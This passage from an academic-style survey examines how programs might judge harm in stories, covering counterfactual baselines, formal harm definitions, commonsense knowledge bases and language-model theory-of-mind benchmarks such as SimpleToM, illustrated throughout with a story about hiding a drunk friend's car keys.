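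Critics of particularism point out that it has difficulty explaining how anyone learns to make moral decisions. If no feature has any general importance, it is unclear what we could carry over from one case to the next. Tuck replies that we don't need general knowledge, because every decision is about a particular situation, and we can weigh the reasons in that situation against one another. Perhaps people can do this, but a program that learns from examples has to carry something over from them to new cases.

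In the Moral Machine, much of a feature's weight carries over from one dilemma to another. A neural network that could learn any interaction between features predicted people's judgements only about one percentage point better than a weighted sum with two extra principles. This counts against a particularism on which features constantly switch between counting for and against an action. But the game leaves out nearly everything that might cause such switches. Players know nothing about the characters' motives or promises, and the characters can gain nothing except survival.

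### Learning a rule from a few agreed cases

Anderson and Anderson's program, GenEth, learns a rule instead of weights from cases that ethicists have already decided. The ethicists describe each dilemma by how far each possible action satisfies or violates certain duties. GenEth then uses inductive logic programming, a technique for finding general rules that fit a set of examples, to produce a rule consistent with their decisions in every case so far. In a made-up example, the rule is that Dan should take Maria's keys if this prevents a serious harm and restricts her freedom only slightly.

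A principle like this can represent interactions without a number for each combination. For example, preventing harm justifies taking the keys only if the restriction is slight, however great the harm. The program can learn the principle from few examples because it searches for a short rule and excludes most of the more complicated rules that would also fit them. Anderson, Anderson and Armen tested an earlier system, MedEthEx, on a type of medical dilemma with 18 possible combinations of three duties. It learned a principle from four training cases that covered the rest.

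The Andersons tested GenEth's principles with an Ethical Turing Test, which compares the program's answers with those of ethicists. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88%. This is higher than any of the accuracies for the Moral Machine, but the results are not comparable because the two projects use different kinds of cases. The later journal paper *GenEth* specifies that the program learns from cases where ethicists agree about both the relevant features and the right action. The Moral Machine asks the public about dilemmas that divide them.

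The ethicists also make many of the moral judgements themselves when they describe a case. Before GenEth can learn anything about Dan, someone has to decide how seriously taking the keys violates Maria's freedom, and two people who disagree about Dan may well disagree about that. Because the program learns only from cases on which the ethicists agree, it has no examples of the kind of dilemma in which Boerstler's participants kept changing their minds.

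## Harmful compared with what?

The rule that Dan should take Maria's keys if this prevents a serious harm refers to an event that may never happen. If Dan takes the keys and Maria stays at home, the story contains a missed wedding but no crash. A program that describes only the harms in the story has nothing to weigh against the missed wedding, so it also has to work out what harm Dan prevented.

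Holmes's doctoral thesis centres on this problem. He notes that we forgive harms that prevent greater ones, excuse bad outcomes when the alternatives seem worse, and condemn people for doing nothing when they could have done something good. All three judgements depend on things that did not happen.

### Five kinds of story

Holmes demonstrates his program on stories of escalating revenge, slaps on the wrist, preventive harm, self-defence and dilemmas. The examples below are invented, not his, and show the sort of alternative each case requires.

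| Kind of story | What happens | Alternative | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive harm | Maria has been drinking, so Dan hides her keys. | Dan leaves the keys alone and Maria crashes. | We forgive Dan. |
| Self-defence | A mugger attacks Maria, who breaks his arm. | Maria does not resist and the mugger stabs her. | We excuse Maria. |
| Dilemma | A nurse has one dose of a drug and two dying patients. She saves one. | She saves the other patient, or neither. | We excuse the nurse for the death. |
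| Slap on the wrist | A court fines a man £5 for deliberately breaking Maria's wrist. | The court gives him the usual sentence. | We criticise the court. |
| Escalating revenge | Dan hides Maria's keys, so her brother burns down Dan's house. | The brother hides Dan's keys, or does nothing. | We condemn the brother more than we would for a smaller revenge. |

In the self-defence story, Maria might also have run away. If she could easily have done so, breaking the mugger's arm is harder to excuse. A program that compares breaking his arm only with standing still will therefore excuse too much.

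The £5 fine is a difficult case for any program that looks for the least harmful alternative, because the usual sentence would harm the man more. To criticise the court, the program needs information about the normal penalty for the offence and a reason why a lower one is a problem. A lower penalty might leave Maria without justice, for example, or encourage other attacks. The relevant alternative is what the court should have done, not what it would otherwise have done, because it may have been certain to impose the fine.

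In the revenge story, Genesis's concept pattern for revenge would match whether the brother hid Dan's keys or burned down his house. Compared with a reply in kind, the fire is worse in severity, duration and reversibility, so even the dominance rule can identify it as the greater harm.

When a user asked a what-if question, Genesis could already reread a story with events added or removed. For his master's thesis, Holmes wrote a program that compares two stories side by side. In an example from Winston and Holmes, George meets his wife Martha and her lover Alex in a bar. George yells at Alex, and Alex brandishes a knife. Holmes and Winston mention asking what would happen if Alex didn't brandish the knife as a way to argue about self-defence. Suppose George attacks Alex, who then stabs him. Alex has a much better claim to self-defence if George would have attacked even without the knife than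 if the knife provoked the attack.

### Choosing the alternatives

In the knife story, the user chooses the alternative by asking about it, but a program that judges stories without help has to choose its own. It could try every version that results from removing events, but each event can be kept or removed, so a story with 20 events has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 versions, including the original.

A fast program could easily process a million versions, but Genesis is slow. Winston and Holmes show it taking 27 seconds to process a crime story with 35 elements that come directly from the text. At that speed, it would take about 29,000 years to process the story once for each combination of those elements that could be removed.

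Most of these versions would be useless. If we remove Duncan's murder from *Macbeth* but keep everything else, Macduff flees to England for no reason. Removing events also misses some of the best alternatives. Dan could have called Maria a taxi, but the story never mentions one, so deleting events can't produce that version.

Holmes argues in his doctoral thesis that we need specialised knowledge to decide which alternatives to consider. PERSONATE already uses one kind of knowledge that could be used to find them. It infers a character's goal from an action and looks up other ways to reach that goal, which is how it found that Amy could have stolen the ball instead of asking for it.

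The same method would work for Dan if the program had rules like these:

Suppose X's goal is that Y does not drive. As a means to that goal, X could hide Y's keys, call Y a taxi, or persuade Y to stay.

The program now has two alternatives to hiding the keys. If a story contained 20 actions, each with two alternatives, changing one action at a time would give only 40 new versions. Changing them in every combination would give 3²⁰ versions, or about 3.5 billion.

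Searching by goal works less well when the goal itself is bad. If Dan wants to upset Maria, the alternatives are other ways of upsetting her, such as insulting her dress. We condemn him because he could have dropped the goal. The program therefore needs to include doing nothing among the alternatives, whatever the character wants.

The program needs another method to condemn inaction. If Dan watches Maria drive off drunk and she crashes, he performs no action from which the program could infer a goal. It could start from the crash, work backwards through its rules to find ways of preventing it, and check which people in the story were able to use them. Without some limit on this search, the program would also identify everyone in the town who might have phoned her.

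### The cost of a thorough search

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input, *n*. They call a problem tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, and intractable if it grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) applies this distinction to the problems that moral theories ask people to solve.

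He introduces it with the example of a salad bar. If the best salad is a mixture of all the ingredients that taste good by themselves, a customer can check the ingredients one at a time. But two good ingredients may taste terrible together. If every combination has its own taste, a customer who imagines one salad per second needs about 34 years to consider every possible salad from 30 ingredients.

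Harms can combine in the same way. Hiding either Maria's usual keys or her spare set does little harm, because she can use the other set. Hiding both makes her miss the wedding. A program that evaluated each act separately would not detect this harm, but the number of combinations to evaluate grows exponentially with the number of acts.

Stenseke examines theories that judge acts by their consequences, by rules or by the agent's character. He finds that most of the problems they pose are intractable, especially if the agent must find the best possible answer, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. The results concern the hardest cases, so a program may still do well on ordinary stories by accepting an answer that is good enough. But they do imply that a faster computer won't make an exhaustive search practical. At a billion combinations per second, checking every combination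 of 50 ingredients takes 13 days, and checking every combination of 60 takes about 37 years.

How much a program has to search also depends on the verdict. To criticise Dan for hiding the keys, it only has to find one better thing he could have done, but to excuse him because everything else would have been worse, it has to rule out every alternative. A program that excuses people whenever it finds nothing better will therefore be too lenient when it lacks relevant information. Without a rule about taxis, for example, it will conclude that Dan had no choice.

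Besides choosing alternatives, a program has to decide how many people to include and how far into the future to look. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault treat this as a trade-off in *Bounded Morality*, a 2026 workshop paper. They represent the people or groups that matter as points in a graph, with a line wherever the treatment of one directly affects another. The "breadth" of the graph is its number of points plus its number of lines, and "depth" is the number of steps ahead the agent considers. The computation needed to work out one course of action is proportional to breadth times depth, and the total is that amount multiplied by the number of courses of action the agent compares.

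For the car keys story, a small graph might contain Dan, Maria and her sister, with one line from Dan to Maria and another from Maria to her sister. Its breadth is 5, so looking two steps ahead takes 10 units. Adding 60 wedding guests, each with a line to the sister, raises the breadth to 125 and the units needed to 250. With the same 250 units, the program could leave out the guests and follow the three main characters for 50 steps.

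Kanwal and colleagues infer that people with the same values can still disagree. One reader may think about the spoiled party, while another thinks about the years in which the sisters won't speak. This is a plausible source of disagreement, though the model does not show how common it is. In the model, the agent adds everyone's welfare into a single value, so the model would have to change to allow for incomparable outcomes.

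### What would have happened otherwise?

Once a program has some alternatives, it has to choose the baseline against which to measure a harm. The best-known proposal in philosophy is the counterfactual comparative account:

> An act harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off if the agent had not performed it.

The size of the harm is the difference between how well off the person is and how well off they would have been without the action. In the original story, Maria would have reached the wedding if Dan had left her keys alone, so he harmed her.

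This account concerns harm on balance, so the father who pulls out his daughter's sea urchin spines does not harm her if the infection would have been worse. Holmes's approach breaks outcomes into harmful components, so it would record her pain as a harm and then compare it with the infection. The two approaches can lead to the same judgement of the father, but only Holmes's records the pain as a separate harm.

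The account has trouble with pre-emption, where one cause acts before another can. Suppose that Dan's friend Clara would have let down Maria's tyres if Dan had not hidden the keys. Maria would then have missed the wedding anyway, so Dan left her no worse off, and the account implies that he did not harm her. Clara did not harm her either, because she did nothing. The conclusion that nobody harmed Maria is hard to accept, since she missed her sister's wedding because of a spiteful trick.

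Omissions cause the opposite problem. *Doing Away with Harm* (Bradley, 2012) describes a case in which Batman buys golf clubs for Robin but keeps them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had given him the clubs, so keeping them seems to count as a harm. Most people would say only that Batman failed to benefit Robin.

Refusing to count omissions as harms would not solve this, because a nurse who does not give a patient his insulin harms him. The difference seems to be that the patient was entitled to the insulin, while Robin had no claim to the clubs. If so, the baseline depends partly on what people owe one another, and a program cannot find it by prediction alone.

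Alastair Norcross (2005), in *Harming in Context*, argues that no single baseline is correct. In one example, ten people will die unless someone presses one of ten buttons, numbered 0 to 9. The number on the button is how many will die if it is pressed. A man who could press any of them presses 9. He has saved one life compared with pressing nothing, but nine more people die than if he had pressed 0. Norcross thinks the context of a conversation determines which comparison we have in mind, and that no deeper fact settles whether the man harmed anyone.

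A defender of the counterfactual account could reply that we are confusing harm with wrongdoing. If the man would otherwise have pressed nothing, he harmed nobody by pressing 9, and we condemn him because he could have saved nine more people without giving anything up. This reply keeps the baseline fixed, but it makes whether he harmed anyone depend on what he would otherwise have done. If he would have pressed 0, then pressing 9 harmed nine people, even though he had the same buttons and pressed the same one.

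The dispute matters when someone has to decide whether Maria is owed compensation, because Dan and Maria will prefer different baselines. A program that explains its verdicts can easily accommodate Norcross's view. It can report that Dan left Maria worse off than if he had called a taxi but better off than if he had let her drive, and leave readers to argue about which comparison matters.

### Two formal definitions

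Two groups of computer scientists turned these ideas into mathematics in 2022. Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm against a default action, which someone has to specify. Let *a* be the action that the agent took, *y* its outcome and *U*(*y*) the value of that outcome. Let *y*\* be an outcome that might have followed the default action *d*. Leaving out the background circumstances, which their full definition includes, the harm is

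> *h*(*a*, *y*) = Σ P(*y*\* would have followed *d* | *a* and *y* happened) × max(0, *U*(*y*\*) − *U*(*y*)),

where the sum runs over every possible *y*\*. The program considers each thing that might have happened under the default action, given what it knows about what did happen. If the person would have been better off, it counts the difference as harm. If the person would have been worse off, it counts zero. To calculate the benefit, it swaps *U*(*y*\*) and *U*(*y*), so that only the improvements count.

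Averaged over an action's possible outcomes, benefit minus harm equals the expected value of the action minus the expected value of the default. Separating harm from benefit therefore loses no information about the net effect.

Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, give a test with a yes-or-no answer. Each person has a default value, which represents how well off we would normally expect them to be. An action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

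1. The outcome is worse for the person than the default value.
2. Taking this action instead of some other one caused this outcome instead of a better one.

In pre-emption cases, whether an act counts as harm depends mostly on what "caused" means. Halpern's theory of causation allows us to hold some facts as they actually were while we imagine changing another. Clara did not actually let down the tyres. If we hold that fact fixed and imagine that Dan leaves the keys alone, Maria reaches the wedding. So Dan caused her to miss it, and if her default is to attend, he harmed her.

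| | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | An amount of harm | Harm or no harm |
| What someone must choose | A default action | A default value for the person |
| Clara and the tyres | No harm, if the default is to leave the keys alone | Harm, if Maria's default is to attend |
| Batman's golf clubs | No harm, if the default is to keep them | No harm, if Robin's default is to have none |

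Both definitions can give the usual verdict about Batman, but only if the programmer chooses a suitable default. They make the baseline explicit without specifying what it should be. If Batman had promised Robin the clubs, we might set both defaults differently, and Batman would then count as having harmed Robin.

The two definitions also suit different programs. A program that calculates expected harm needs a number for every outcome and probability. Beckers and colleagues' two conditions use only the order of the values, so they look easier to combine with a qualitative comparison like Holmes's. One could define "worse" by dominance, but the test would then give no answer when the outcomes were incomparable.

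### Maria has been drinking

Suppose arriving safely is worth 0, missing the wedding is worth −10, and crashing is worth −100. If Maria drives, she has a 20% chance of crashing. Dan hides her keys, so she is certain to miss the wedding. The default action is to leave the keys alone.

| If Dan had left the keys alone | Chance | Value | Effect of hiding the keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria would have arrived safely | 80% | 0 | Harm of 10 |
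| Maria would have crashed | 20% | −100 | Benefit of 90 |

Hiding the keys has an expected harm of 0.8 × 10 = 8 and an expected benefit of 0.2 × 90 = 18, so the net gain is 10. Comparing the expected values of the two options gives the same answer, because hiding the keys is worth −10 and leaving them alone is worth 0.2 × (−100) = −20.

If we instead make calling a taxi the default, and assume that the taxi would have brought Maria safely to the wedding, hiding the keys has an expected harm of 10 and no benefit. Dan's choice was therefore better than leaving Maria her keys but worse than calling her a taxi.

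The net gain of 10 doesn't show that Maria would probably have arrived safely. In four cases out of five, Dan makes her miss her sister's wedding for nothing, and he can reasonably feel some regret about that. The separate figures also matter when harm and benefit fall on different people. If the crash would have killed a cyclist and left Maria unhurt, she would bear all the harm of Dan's act and the cyclist would get all the benefit.

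Richens and colleagues give a medical example in which two drugs have the same net effect. Half of the patients with a disease recover without treatment. The first drug cures 60% of the patients who take it and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% recover in total. The second drug cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. If the allergy is unrelated to who would have recovered untreated, half of the people it kills would have survived without the drug. The second drug therefore kills 10% of all patients who take it when they would otherwise have lived, while the first kills nobody.

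To make a program avoid such harms, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty from the value of each outcome. The penalty is the harm multiplied by a number *λ* that sets the extra weight given to harm. Hiding Maria's keys is then worth −10 − 8*λ*, and leaving them alone is still worth −20, so hiding them is better only if *λ* is less than 1.25. A machine that gives harm more weight than this would let her drive, which is a problem for the view that a strong aversion to causing harm makes a machine safe.

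Harm is also hard to measure in practice, because nobody can observe both what happened to a patient who took a drug and what would have happened to the same patient without it. In a trial of the allergenic drug, 20% of the treated patients would die and 50% of the untreated patients would recover. These figures alone are compatible with any level of harm from 0 to 20%, because the patients who died might all have died anyway or might all have recovered without the drug. To narrow the range, we need to know how the drug kills people and whether the allergy is related to the disease. Similarly, Dan can use statistics about drunk drivers to estimate how likely a crash was, but he will never find out whether Maria would have had one.

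### How imagined alternatives change people's judgements

*Moral hindsight for good actions and the effects of imagined alternatives to reality* (Byrne and Timmons, 2018) reports five experiments on whether these comparisons affect moral judgements. In one story, Jill falls in front of an oncoming truck and Ann runs into the traffic to save her. Participants judged whether Ann should have done this.

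People who learned that Jill escaped with minor bruises were more convinced that Ann should have acted, but learning that Jill suffered life-threatening injuries did not make people less convinced. The researchers then told participants what would have happened without Ann's action. Participants approved of the action more strongly if they read that things would have been worse, and less strongly if they read that things would have turned out the same. Their approval shifted even when they had already given a judgement based on the outcome. The effect of hindsight also appeared in stories about less serious matters, such as sport.

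Byrne and Timmons explain these results by the causes that people infer. If Jill would have suffered the same injuries anyway, Ann's action made no difference to her. This fits the idea that people compare an outcome with a baseline. But participants could not tell from the story alone what would have happened without Ann, so the added sentence also gave them new information. The experiments therefore do not separate the effect of imagining an alternative from the effect of learning more about the rescue.

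In *Counterfactual and semi-factual thoughts in moral judgements about failed attempts to harm*, Parkinson and Byrne (2017) found that people thought an attacker who failed deserved more blame and punishment when they imagined how things could have turned out worse than when they thought only about what happened. In the first of two experiments, this effect appeared only when the attacker had no reason for the attempt. In the second, it also appeared for accidental near-misses. It did not appear in either experiment when another cause brought about the harm anyway.

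In the car keys story, this suggests that people would blame a spiteful Dan more after imagining that Maria had not found her spare key, even though she reached the wedding on time. A model of human judgement would have to represent which alternative a reader has in mind, not just which alternatives exist. This sensitivity would be a fault in an impartial machine, because a lawyer could change its verdict by choosing which alternative to mention.

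People already use comparisons this way. After American soldiers tortured prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, some politicians and commentators argued that the prisoners would have suffered more under Saddam Hussein. Keith Markman and colleagues (2008) found that such comparisons make people more tolerant of human rights violations. The excuse works only while nobody mentions that the soldiers could have guarded the prisoners without torturing them.

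## Where does the commonsense knowledge come from?

The car keys story has just three short sentences, and they leave out most of what a reader uses to judge Dan.

| To work out | A program needs facts such as these |
|---|---|
| The harms | Most cars do not start without their keys. A wedding takes place once, at a fixed time. People usually want to attend a sister's wedding. |
| Severity | Missing a sister's wedding is worse than missing an ordinary party. |
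| Duration | Replacing car keys takes a few days. People may regret missing a family wedding for years. |
| Reversibility | Returning the keys restores the use of the car. Nothing restores the missed ceremony. |
| Intention | People rarely hide someone else's keys by mistake. Friends often know about each other's family weddings. |
| Alternatives | Taxis and lifts also get people to weddings. Walking works only over short distances. |

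General features keep the list of moral rules short. The rule that irreversible harms are worse covers a missed wedding, a deleted recording and a lost leg. But someone still has to supply the fact that each of these is irreversible. If a program recognises a thousand kinds of loss and describes them by five features, it needs only five rules to specify which values are worse, but it needs a value for each feature of each loss, which makes 5,000. Even those are not enough, because the values depend on the circumstances. A day without a phone is a nuisance for most people but a danger for someone with a broken ankle on a mountain.

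### Why hand-written rules run out

Low (2011), in *Story Understanding in Genesis*, wrote nearly 50 rules so that Genesis could connect the events in a summary of *Dune*, a novel about noble houses fighting over a desert planet. Genesis used them to build a network of over a hundred events. Some of the rules apply almost anywhere, such as the rule that people become unhappy when something they wanted does not happen. Others fit only this plot, such as the rules about land, which let a ruler take territory from one subject and grant it to another. Low admits that the land rules need more work before anyone could use them in a different story.

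Representing harm in Genesis took a surprising number of rules. Suppose Abel dislikes Cain and kicks him. Under one rule, kicking people harms them, and under another, people may harm those they dislike. Genesis can link Abel's dislike to the harm but not to the kick, so the kick seems to have no motive. Low could fix this by adding a rule that people may kick those they dislike, but he would need similar rules for shoving, punching and insulting, and then a second set for people who act out of anger. With *m* harmful actions and *n* motives, this makes *m* + *n* + *mn* rules, so fifty actions and ten motives would need 560.

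Low's solution was a rule that writes other rules:

> If A may explain C, and B always leads to C, then A may explain B.

Here A is the dislike, B is the kick and C is the harm. The programmer now writes only *m* + *n* rules, or 60 in the example, and Genesis generates the other 500.

The shortcut can go wrong. In a story about Rasputin, it produced a rule that Low calls strange. The same might happen with harms. Suppose one rule is that giving someone an injection hurts them, and another is that people may hurt those they dislike. Genesis would conclude that people may give injections to those they dislike. If a nurse in a story gave an injection to a patient she disliked, the program would explain the injection by her dislike, and a program that assigns blame would treat her as malicious.

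Exceptions are a bigger problem than the number of rules. People usually want to attend a sister's wedding, but not if they have quarrelled with her, unless they hope to make up. Other situations are too rare for anyone to have written a rule for them. If Dan swallowed the keys, readers would understand that Maria could not drive, but a rule about hiding keys would not match. Rules can also conflict. Maria might be angry with Dan because she missed the wedding, or grateful because he saved her from a crash. A programmer could write a rule for each reaction without noticing that some stories match both.

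Low's version of Genesis could not resolve simple contradictions because it had no record of what was true at a given moment. It treated all the events in a story as happening together, so a character who died counted as both alive and dead. In *Dune*, it recorded every house that ever held the planet as controlling it at once. If Dan returned the keys, this program would have recorded both that Maria can drive and that she cannot, so it could not have determined how long the harm lasted or that Dan had reversed it. Low suggested attaching a time to each event, and Winston had begun to let writers divide a story into stages with the word "Then". To describe harms by duration and reversibility, a program needs to represent when a fact stops being true, as well as the fact itself.

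### Large collections of facts

In the 1980s, the computer scientist Doug Lenat and his colleagues began writing down the everyday facts that people take for granted, in a form a computer could use. Their project, Cyc, grew to millions of facts. One is that someone who dies stays dead, a fact about reversibility that the 2011 version of Genesis lacked. By 2019 Cyc also had more than 1,100 specialised procedures for drawing conclusions, and Lenat used *Romeo and Juliet* to show how complex its conclusions could be.

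In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2021) define common sense as the ability to use everyday knowledge effectively to achieve practical goals. They argue that no quantity of stored facts amounts to this ability. They compare systems like Cyc to a calculator because the user chooses the question and decides what the answer is for, and the system has no goals or history that would make the answer matter to it.

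Part of this criticism has little force against a program that judges stories, which doesn't need goals of its own because the user has already asked it to judge Dan. But Brachman and Levesque also ask how a system decides which facts to consult, and this question applies to any system that judges stories. A large collection might record that keys are made of metal, that locksmiths can replace them and that people often keep them in their pockets. Only the fact about locksmiths helps determine whether Dan's act is reversible, and the program has to find it among millions of others.

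In *Understanding Stories with Large-Scale Commonsense*, Williams, Lieberman and Winston (2017) built Aspire, an addition to Genesis that takes facts about people's goals from ConceptNet, a collection of everyday facts supplied mostly by volunteers. Each ConceptNet entry links two phrases by one of 27 relations and has a confidence score. For example, "gain weight" is linked to "exercise" by the relation "causes desire". Aspire uses about 12,000 entries from the four relations that concern goals, whereas Genesis users had written only dozens of inference rules by hand.

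ConceptNet's entries are only roughly true, and strict logic can turn them into mistakes. Volleyball is a sport and sports take place on fields, but people usually play volleyball indoors or on a beach. Aspire therefore adds a goal to a story only if it finds both a cause for the goal and an action towards it. In one example, it processes a story about a man named Sean:

1. Sean is gaining weight. ConceptNet lists exercise as something people want when they gain weight, so Aspire records it as a possible goal but does not yet add it to the story.
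2. Sean rides his bike to work. ConceptNet lists exercise as a reason for riding a bike, so Aspire adds the goal and links it to both events.

If Sean never did anything that counted as exercise, Aspire would leave the goal out of the story. Aspire also restricts which phrases it looks up. For "Matt loses his book", it looks up losing a book but not books in general, because most of ConceptNet's facts about books apply to someone who has one.

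With Aspire, Genesis could interpret a summary of the Mexican-American War without any hand-written rules. It linked the United States' greed to its capture of Mexico City, inferred that the country wanted to conquer its opponent, and used this inference to explain how the country gained land. Genesis can show the user the ConceptNet entry behind each inference.

Williams and colleagues also asked five young men to rate thirteen of Aspire's answers to questions about two stories, after correcting the answers' grammar. The average plausibility rating was an encouraging 4.77 out of 5. But all the questions concerned inferences that Aspire had made with ConceptNet's help, so the rating doesn't show how many obvious inferences it missed.

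When a character takes any action towards a goal, Aspire treats the goal as achieved. This mistake would be serious in a program that judges people. ConceptNet lists dancing as a reason for playing music, so if Matt wants to dance and plays some music, Aspire adds that he dances. Similarly, if Maria wants to get to the wedding and sets off for her car, Aspire could add that she gets there, which would remove the harm from the story. If Dan tries to stop her and fails, it could add that he succeeds. Cushman's experiments show that people blame a successful attempt more than a failed one, so this error could change the verdict on Dan even if the rest of the program worked.

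Williams's master's thesis, *A commonsense approach to story understanding*, also used ConceptNet to apply hand-written rules more flexibly, so that one rule covered ten to a hundred times as many cases. This helps with a problem Low found in WordNet, which places "punch", "shoot" and "strike" under three unrelated senses of "hit", so a rule about hitting does not automatically cover all three. Looser matching would help a program find more harms, but it could do less to describe them, because none of the four relations Aspire uses records how long a loss lasts or what would restore it.

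Researchers also tried generating new facts automatically. For COMET, in 2019, they further trained a language model on existing collections of everyday facts so that it could generate entries for events the collections did not contain. Given an event such as one person hiding another's keys, it can generate what the first person wanted and how the second feels. Brachman and Levesque regard it as one more attempt to enlarge the store of knowledge. A generator that processes one sentence at a time will also produce the same motive for Dan hiding Maria's keys whether or not she has been drinking. Later generators used the rest of the story and produced more coherent results.

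### What language models infer and what they use

Anyone can now put commonsense questions directly to a general-purpose language model instead of consulting a stored collection of knowledge, so a programmer no longer has to foresee that Dan might swallow the keys. But the model's answers about what people know and want may or may not affect its moral judgements.

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested this with 1,147 stories of two sentences each. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The stories never state what Mary knows. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and the researchers kept only those that three human annotators all judged valid. Each story comes with three questions:

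- **Awareness:** Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- **Behaviour:** Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- **Judgement:** Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A later version of the study added newer models. The table shows some of the results, with the models in order of release.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
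|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

All six models almost always answered correctly that Mary would not know about the mould, but four of them usually answered that she was unreasonable to buy the chips. These four scored well below 50%, so they were not just guessing. Their answers apparently depended on the state of the chips instead of on what she could have known.

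In the version of the car keys story in which Dan puts the keys in a drawer while tidying up, a model with this fault would correctly answer that he had no idea Maria needed them, and then criticise him anyway. This would be a bad fault in a model of human judgement, because in Cushman's experiments the agent's belief affected people's verdicts more than anything else did. (Buying mouldy chips is hardly a moral matter, so the scores for moral judgements might be different.)

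The last four models in the table generate a chain of reasoning before they answer, and as a group they did better than the first two. But newer models did not always do better. GPT-5 (2025) did worse than o1-preview (2024) on both behaviour and judgement.

The design of the test may exaggerate the gap. Every main character in SimpleToM is unaware of the important fact, so the right answer about awareness is always "no" and the right answer about judgement is always that the behaviour was reasonable. A model that answered every question negatively would score 100% on the first question and 0% on the third without inferring anything about Mary. A negative bias cannot fully explain the results, because the models also did much worse on the behaviour question, which offers a choice between two actions, than on the awareness question. Gu and colleagues also report that people answer the three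 kinds of question more consistently than the models do. Adding stories in which Mary has noticed the mould would help to distinguish a negative bias from a failure to use what the model has inferred.

Reminding models of their own answers provides better evidence that they fail to use their inferences. Gu and colleagues repeated the behaviour and judgement questions with the model's own answer about awareness included in the prompt. The reminder contained only what the model had already produced, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on judgement rose from 24.9% to 84.1%. The reminder raised GPT-4o's score only to 42.2%, and that of Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, from 10.0% to 25.8%. Asking the three models to think step by step brought their scores to between 35% and 39%.

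One of GPT-4o's answers illustrates why step-by-step reasoning often fails. Emily is carrying a toolbox that contains a venomous snake, and her neighbour sees her with the toolbox. GPT-4o's reasoning was that the neighbour would keep a safe distance because of the danger, but it did not account for the fact that the neighbour could not see the snake.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found the same gap in three much smaller models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on awareness, 28.9% on behaviour and 26.2% on judgement. A reminder raised its behaviour score to 63.2%. Adding a short round of training on an answered question from the same family of scenarios raised it to 69.7%. The researchers undid this training before each new case.

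Helping a model with one task sometimes made it worse at another. When the researchers put an answered question in the prompt instead of training Llama on it, the model's score on behaviour rose to 66.0% but its score on judgement fell to 14.0%. Saxena and colleagues point out that an improvement does not prove that a model already had the necessary knowledge, because the answered examples may supply some of it. A remaining error also does not prove that the model lacks the ability.

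Gu and colleagues had also tested Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded 88.1% for awareness, 38.5% for behaviour and 54.6% for judgement. The judgement score is about twice the one Saxena and colleagues later recorded on the same collection of questions. This may be because Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two answers, while Gu and colleagues apparently had it write an answer. The difference is a reason not to treat one score as a measure of how much common sense a model has.

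These results show that the gap persisted in GPT-5 and in small models tested in 2026, but not how the strongest models released since GPT-5 would do.

### Duration, reversibility and intention

SimpleToM covers only part of what a program needs to judge intention. It tests whether a model can tell if a character is aware of a fact, but not if the character wants a harm to happen. A model could get every question right and still be unable to tell whether Dan hid the keys out of spite or to keep them from his son.

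Saxena and colleagues also used three other collections of questions, about where people believe objects are, what attitudes they have and how their states of mind change. None of the questions is about how long a loss lasts or whether anyone could reverse it. The closest are in DynToM, which cover characters' mental states across several connected scenes. Predicting whether Maria will still be upset next year would also require following her mental state over time. Each DynToM question has seven or eight possible answers, so guessing would score about 13%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 19.7%, or 32.6% with answered examples in the prompt. GPT-oss-20B, a small model from OpenAI, scored 13.0%, no better than chance.

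Language models may still be able to judge duration and reversibility. Many of the relevant facts, such as how long a wrist takes to heal or whether a locksmith can replace a car key, are simple and widely discussed in print, unlike the changing beliefs of several characters. The hard cases are stories in which a detail changes the usual answer. A good test would use pairs of stories that differ in only one detail. For example, Dan might delete a friend's recording, with the friend having a backup in only one of the stories. In another pair, he might throw away either an ordinary bus ticket or a ticket for the last bus before a border closed. To pass, a model would have to change its answer when people do, and keep it the same when the detail is irrelevant.

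Language models have greatly reduced the coverage problem. Low had to write nearly 50 rules for one summary, and Aspire could only use facts that someone had put into ConceptNet, whereas a language model will give some answer about almost any loss. But the programmer now has to find out which answers are wrong. Anyone can read and correct a hand-written rule, and Aspire can show the ConceptNet entry behind an inference. A language model can also give reasons, but these may not be what produced its answer, and the answer may change if the question is reworded.

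A model can still contain the right fact and fail to apply it, a difficulty close to the one Brachman and Levesque saw in Cyc. The models were nearly always right when asked directly whether Mary knew about the mould, and went wrong mainly when they had to take her ignorance into account without being told to. This suggests that a program that judges by features should ask about each feature separately. If a language model answers only the direct question about Dan's knowledge, and a written rule then determines how much that knowledge affects his blame, the program avoids the step at which these models most often failed. It would still misjudge Dan's blame whenever the model answered that question wrongly.

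## How do other models with explicit structure judge harm?

By 1990, the psychologist Thomas Shultz had a program that used written rules to turn facts about someone's mind into a judgement of blame. Several later models also compute their judgements in steps that a reader can inspect. These models mainly represent the person who caused a harm and why that person acted, and they largely leave out how long the harm lasts and whether anyone can undo it.

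### Rules for cause, responsibility and blame

Shultz, in *A Rule Based Model of Judging Harm-doing*, presents the Moral Reasoner as a model of how ordinary people, including children from about the age of five, judge someone who may have harmed another person. The program works through four questions, and moves on only if the answers so far count against the accused:

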